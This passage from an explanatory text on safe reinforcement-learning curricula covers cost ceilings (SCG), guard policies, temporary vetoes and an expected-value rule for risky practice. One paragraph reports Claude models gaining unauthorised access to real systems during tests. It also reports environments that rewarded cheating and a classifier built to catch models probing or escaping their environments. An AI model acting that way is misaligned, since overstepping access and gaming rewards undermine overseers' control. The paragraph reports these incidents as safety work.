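A sampler can exclude some tasks, weight the rest, and readmit an excluded task later in training, once the agent can attempt it safely. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) tested a method that does all three, Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

### A ceiling on predicted cost

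In SCG's experiments, the agent gets a reward for completing a task and a cost for doing damage. The designer specifies target tasks and the program picks easier tasks that lead up to them, so the agent does not invent its own goals.

In the simplest experiment, the agent starts in the bottom left corner of a maze and has to reach goals along the top. Hazards lie in between, but a longer route on the right is safe. Each task consists of a goal position and a tolerance, which is how close the agent has to get. An older method called CURROT moves the practice goals towards the targets as the agent's rewards improve. It doesn't account for the hazards, so it soon places goals among them. The agent then either crosses the hazards or stays out and fails. SCG moves the goals along the safe route and gives any goal among the hazards a tolerance large enough for the agent to reach it from outside.

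Each round of SCG has five steps:

1. The agent attempts 20 or 40 tasks, and the program records the reward and cost of each.
2. A learning algorithm that tries to keep costs under a limit updates the policy.
3. The program sorts the attempted tasks into successes and failures.
4. It uses these records to predict the reward and cost of other tasks.
5. It chooses new tasks as close as possible to the targets, but admits only those with a predicted reward of at least 0.6 and a predicted cost under a ceiling. The new tasks must also stay within a set distance of the successes.

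The ceiling in step 5 is a veto that can be lifted. For example, a kitchen robot that spills a lot could not practise carrying a kettle of boiling water until the task's predicted cost fell below the ceiling.

The definition of success in step 3 changes over three phases. At first, a task succeeds if its cost is no higher than the median among the stored successes. Once that median falls below the ceiling, a task succeeds if its reward is above the median reward instead. Once the median reward reaches 0.6, a task has to meet both standards, and practice moves towards the targets.

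In the first two phases, the program also gives each success a weight of

α × cost score + (1 − α) × reward score.

A task's cost score is proportional to how far its cost is below the median, and its reward score is proportional to how far its reward is above the median. Neither score can be negative. Suppose the median cost is 4, the median reward is 0.3, and only two stored tasks have a below-median cost or an above-median reward. Carrying a nearly empty kettle has a cost of 1 and a reward of 0.2, and carrying a half-full one has a cost of 3 and a reward of 0.8.

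| α | Nearly empty kettle | Half-full kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only cost counts) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0 (only reward counts) | 0 | 1 |

SCG starts with α at 1 and reduces it to 0 by the end of the second phase. In two of the four environments, part of this reduction is gradual. The weights affect practice only indirectly, by defining the region of successful tasks that the next batch must stay near.

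### Results against CURROT and its safer versions

Koprulu and colleagues measured damage during training by adding up, over all episodes, the amount by which the expected cost exceeded a limit of zero. They compared SCG with CURROT and two modified versions of CURROT. One subtracts the cost from the reward, and the other replaces the minimum reward with a maximum cost. All the methods used the same learning algorithm.

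SCG's final agents had zero cost and the highest success rate in all four environments, judged by the median run. The published results are mostly plots without printed values, so the table describes how each of the other methods compared with SCG.

| Environment | CURROT | Cost subtracted from reward | Maximum cost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (10 runs) | equal success (100%), much more damage in training | similar or less damage, but success varied between runs | similar or less damage, but success varied between runs |
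| Car driving to a goal (5 runs) | lower success | similar damage, less reliable success | similar damage, less reliable success |
| Passage (5 runs) | close, but failed in some runs | similar success, less reliable | close, but failed in some runs |
| Pushing a box (5 runs) | close on success, more damage | close on success, more damage | close on success, more damage |

SCG therefore did not always cause the least damage. In the maze, some methods caused as little or less but did not reliably learn the task. ALP-GMM, the learning-progress sampler described earlier, accumulated damage very quickly in the maze and still failed at the target tasks.

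Another experiment with the box shows what the weights add to the ceiling. When Koprulu and colleagues skipped the first two phases, the program still applied the ceiling but no longer favoured low-cost or high-reward tasks. This version caused the most damage of the five they tried and was the only one that did not reach the highest median success rate. When they skipped only the low-cost phase, the agent succeeded as often, but several runs produced unsafe final policies. This is the closest available evidence that exclusion works better with weights than without them, although it comes from only five runs per version in one environment. They did not test the weights without the ceiling.

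Lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.5 reduced damage during training in some runs, but results varied more and several final agents caused damage in the target tasks. Perhaps the stricter ceiling excluded tasks that would have taught the agents to avoid hazards.

The environments also suited SCG, because in all of them a curriculum that ignores cost leads the agent into hazards. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, gives more mixed results for curricula in general. Curricula helped in some tasks but not in Point Goal, where training directly on the hard version worked just as well.

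### Where the cost estimates can fail

The program learns a task's cost from attempts at that task or similar ones, so the agent may have to do some damage before the veto takes effect. If all the initial tasks are dangerous, the first phase only identifies the less dangerous half. Koprulu and colleagues acknowledge that SCG may then need several rounds to find safe tasks, and that it does not guarantee a limit on total damage. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) seeks such a guarantee by generating training scenarios under constraints that hold with a stated probability.

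Similar tasks can also differ greatly in how much harm they do. A robot may safely put a glass bowl in the microwave many times, and a program that treats all bowls alike will then predict little harm from microwaving a metal one. The program's records can also go out of date as the policy changes.

The most serious weakness is that the ceiling applies to an average. Suppose a task starts a fire in one attempt out of 2,000, and the designer gives a fire a cost of 1,000. The expected cost is 0.5, below the ceiling of 1 that SCG used in three environments. Even with a perfect estimate, the program would admit the task, and 500 attempts would carry a 22% chance of at least one fire. The recorded cost would probably be zero until the first fire.

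SCG also needs a cost the program can measure. A simulator can count collisions, but opening the drawer with the medical letters damages nothing, so the owner's objection would have to be a separate veto.

### Guarding actions and leaving the goal open

A designer can let the agent attempt a dangerous goal and block dangerous actions along the way, instead of excluding the goal. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) does this with two policies. The safety policy does not depend on the goal and learns only to return to a safe zone, such as the states in which a cart's pole is nearly upright. It trains first, in a simulator that can start it from any state. The goal policy then trains from scratch, and the safety policy takes over when the risk gets too high.

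The program measures risk by how long the safety policy would need to return to the safe zone. The safety policy earns a reward of 1 for each step in the zone, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1. If it arrives after T steps and stays, its total reward is

x = γ^T / (1 − γ), so T = log((1 − γ)x) / log γ.

With γ at 0.99, for example, a predicted total of 50 means a return in 69 steps. The program predicts a range of outcomes and averages the worst tenth. In the cart experiment, the safety policy took over when this average exceeded 70 steps and gave back control when it fell below 30. The program also predicted how close the cart or pole would come to failing, and treated anything within a small margin of failure as maximum risk.

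The cart agent trained for 500,000 steps in each of 12 runs and made at most 27 mistakes in any run. A simulated drone made at most 7 in a million steps, over nine runs. Some runs had no mistakes, whereas agents without the guard made hundreds. The guarded cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% without it. The drone did almost as well with the guard as without it, but its results varied more.

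The cart's success falls partly because its furthest goals are about 2.16 metres from the centre of the track, where the safety margin begins. The track ends at 2.4 metres, so a cautious estimate of where the cart will stop puts those goals out of reach. When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues set both thresholds at 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but made many more mistakes. Separate thresholds of 70 and 30 gave the best balance on the cart, but equal thresholds were safer on the drone. A designer would therefore have to tune the guard for each robot, and tuning it on a real robot would involve mistakes.

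The guard's effectiveness depends on the safety policy. Of the four safety policies the experimenters trained for the cart, one allowed no mistakes in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. With the chosen thresholds, every mistake on the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the program had detected the danger too late. Before a typical failure, the networks' risk estimates differed widely, which suggests that the safety policy had little practice in such situations. The designer could use this disagreement to trigger an earlier switch, but the experimenters did not test that.

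Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so 27 mistakes amount to at most 2.7% of episodes. That rate could be acceptable for a cart that someone can set upright again, but not for a robot that could start a fire.

Guards are easier to build when the agent always has a safe action available. A kitchen robot can often stop safely, but a drone that stops its motors in flight will crash. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) describes agents that learn to use an emergency action, and their final policies had zero probability of entering an unsafe state in two simulated tasks. *SafeExplorer* (2026) deals with the harder case in which the recovery policy often fails. Its safety results are also all simulated, and they depend on an existing recovery policy.

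A guard suits a goal that is dangerous only when the agent does it badly, such as carrying boiling water. It is of little use when achieving the goal is itself harmful. If a guard stops the robot each time it is about to switch on the microwave with a metal pan inside, the robot's success rate stays at zero. A learning-progress sampler then gives the goal little weight, but if there is an exploration floor, the robot will keep returning to it. A veto would avoid wasting those episodes and would not depend on the guard working every time.

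### Temporary vetoes and changing multipliers

A designer can also apply different rules to different kinds of disfavoured goal, vetoing those that could cause irreversible harm and giving dull ones a small multiplier. This requires labelling dangerous goals separately. If the number of dull goals kept growing, a cap on their total share could replace the fixed multiplier.

A veto can also last for only part of training. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão) starts agents in safer environments and moves them to riskier ones later, either in a fixed order or according to each agent's performance. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) does the opposite, gradually tightening the constraints during training. This lets the agent learn the task before it has to meet the strictest limits. But the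 limits are then loosest when the agent is least skilled, so this approach would suit a simulator better than a real environment such as a kitchen.

People can also lift a veto after reviewing it. In the jar example, suppose the sampler vetoes "twist the lid off a jar" until a reviewer restores it to full weight after 20,000 of the 66,667 episodes. The robot then masters the lid at about episode 28,000 and reaches the jam about 22 times, compared with 33 times if nobody had disfavoured the lid and less than once under a permanent veto. If the review comes after about episode 58,700, the robot does not have time to master the lid, so a late review can be almost as harmful as a wrong veto. The reviewer would also have to rely on a simulation or a demonstration for evidence.

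Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used temporary vetoes in 2026, although its agents did not set their own curriculum. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape an environment and added it to the paused environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review and others an updated classifier. During an earlier freeze, which began in April and lasted about a month, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its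 production mix for problems such as rewards that a model could obtain by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Reviewers sometimes kept flawed environments in training by dismissing correct warnings as false alarms. In a later post about the incidents, Anthropic said it had renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

Finally, the program can change a multiplier as evidence comes in. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a program that predicts future safety costs from completed attempts and uses the predictions to decide which conditions a legged robot trains in next. The predictions affect only this choice, not the robot's reward. A goal sampler could likewise raise a goal's multiplier as the goal's predicted harm falls.

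| Combination | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on predicted cost, with weights | Koprulu and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments |
| Open goal with guarded actions | Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested it on a simulated cart and drone |
| Safer environments first | Toonen and Simão developed fixed and adaptive versions, for environments rather than an agent's own goals |
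| Weights that follow predicted harm | *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* applies it to training conditions, not goals |
| Veto lifted after human review | Anthropic used it in practice, without a controlled comparison |
| Veto for irreversible harm, multiplier for dullness | no test found |

### Comparing the value of practice with its harm

To choose between these options for a particular goal, a designer can compare what practice would gain with the harm it would do. Let V be the value of what the practice would unlock and p the chance that it unlocks it. Let n be the number of attempts needed, h the average repairable harm per attempt, r the chance per attempt of an irreversible event, and L the loss if that event happens. Practice is worth allowing if

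p × V > n × h + (1 − (1 − r)^n) × L.

This is an argument from expected value, and nobody appears to have tested it in a goal sampler. The table applies it to a goal that takes 500 attempts to master and is certain to unlock a value of 100. An irreversible event would reduce value by 10,000.

| Repairable harm per attempt | Chance of irreversible event per attempt | Total expected harm | Allow? |
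|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | no |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 + 5 = 10 | yes |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 + 488 = 493 | no |

With no irreversible risk, the break-even harm is 0.2 per attempt. With a repairable harm of 0.01, the break-even irreversible risk is about 1 in 52,000 per attempt.

An agent that practises a risky stepping stone too little can do harm without learning the skill, as in the jar example, so the designer should usually either allow enough practice or veto the stepping stone.

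The only harm from a dull goal is lost practice time. If an episode spent on favoured goals is worth 0.02, 500 attempts at the dull goal lose 10, which is worthwhile if they have more than a 10% chance of unlocking the value of 100. If the chance is lower, OMNI's multiplier of 0.001 would allow about four attempts, which lose less than 0.1. That is so close to the loss under a veto that the designer can choose whichever rule is easier to run and reverse.

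V should include only value the agent could not get more easily in another way. If a person can open the jar before each attempt at the jam, practising with the lid adds much less value. A guard can also make practice worth allowing. Suppose it prevents 95% of the damage in the second row of the table, but leaves the robot only a 70% chance of mastering the skill. The expected harm falls from 500 to 25 and the expected value from 100 to 70, so the value now exceeds the harm.

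The rule lets a benefit to one person outweigh harm to another. This is a poor way to decide about the drawer of medical letters, because the owner is entitled to refuse even if everyone else would gain. The designer should veto goals that someone has a right to forbid before weighing any benefits against harms.

### When the harm is uncertain

Suppose the designer believes the harm per attempt is probably 0.01 but could be 1. With a 10% chance of the higher figure, the average harm is 0.109 per attempt, or about 55 over 500 attempts, so practice is still worth allowing. With a 20% chance, the total is about 104, and practice is no longer worth allowing. A decision based only on the designer's best guess, which is 0.01 in both cases, would miss this difference.

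The designer can do better by allowing practice on the condition that it stops if the harm turns out to be high. If the first attempt reveals which figure is right, then even with a 20% chance of the higher one the expected gain is

0.8 × (100 − 5) − 0.2 × 1 = 75.8.

A veto would gain nothing, and committing to all 500 attempts would lose 4 on average.

One attempt may reveal very little if the harm is rare. Suppose in the bad case each attempt has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 100, which also averages 1 per attempt. Practice that stops at the first damage still has an expected gain of about 56, because the robot can do that damage only once. Temporary permission is therefore often best when the harm is uncertain but people could afford to repair it.

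Stopping after the first event does not help if that event is irreversible. Suppose the designer is 99% sure that the chance of such an event is one in a million per attempt, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in 100. The chance of an irreversible event over 500 attempts is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is one in 100. With the same loss of 10,000 and a repairable harm of 0.01 per attempt, the total expected harm is 109, so the designer should refuse practice that would unlock a value of 100.

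It is also hard to settle the question by counting safe attempts. To be 95% confident that the risk is below the break-even point of about 1 in 52,000, the designer would need to see roughly 157,000 attempts without an irreversible event, more than 300 times as many as the robot needs to learn the skill. The evidence would have to come from another source, such as a simulator that models the hazard accurately or hardware that cannot deliver enough power to start a fire. Until the designer has such evidence, a veto is the better choice, even if the estimated risk is small.
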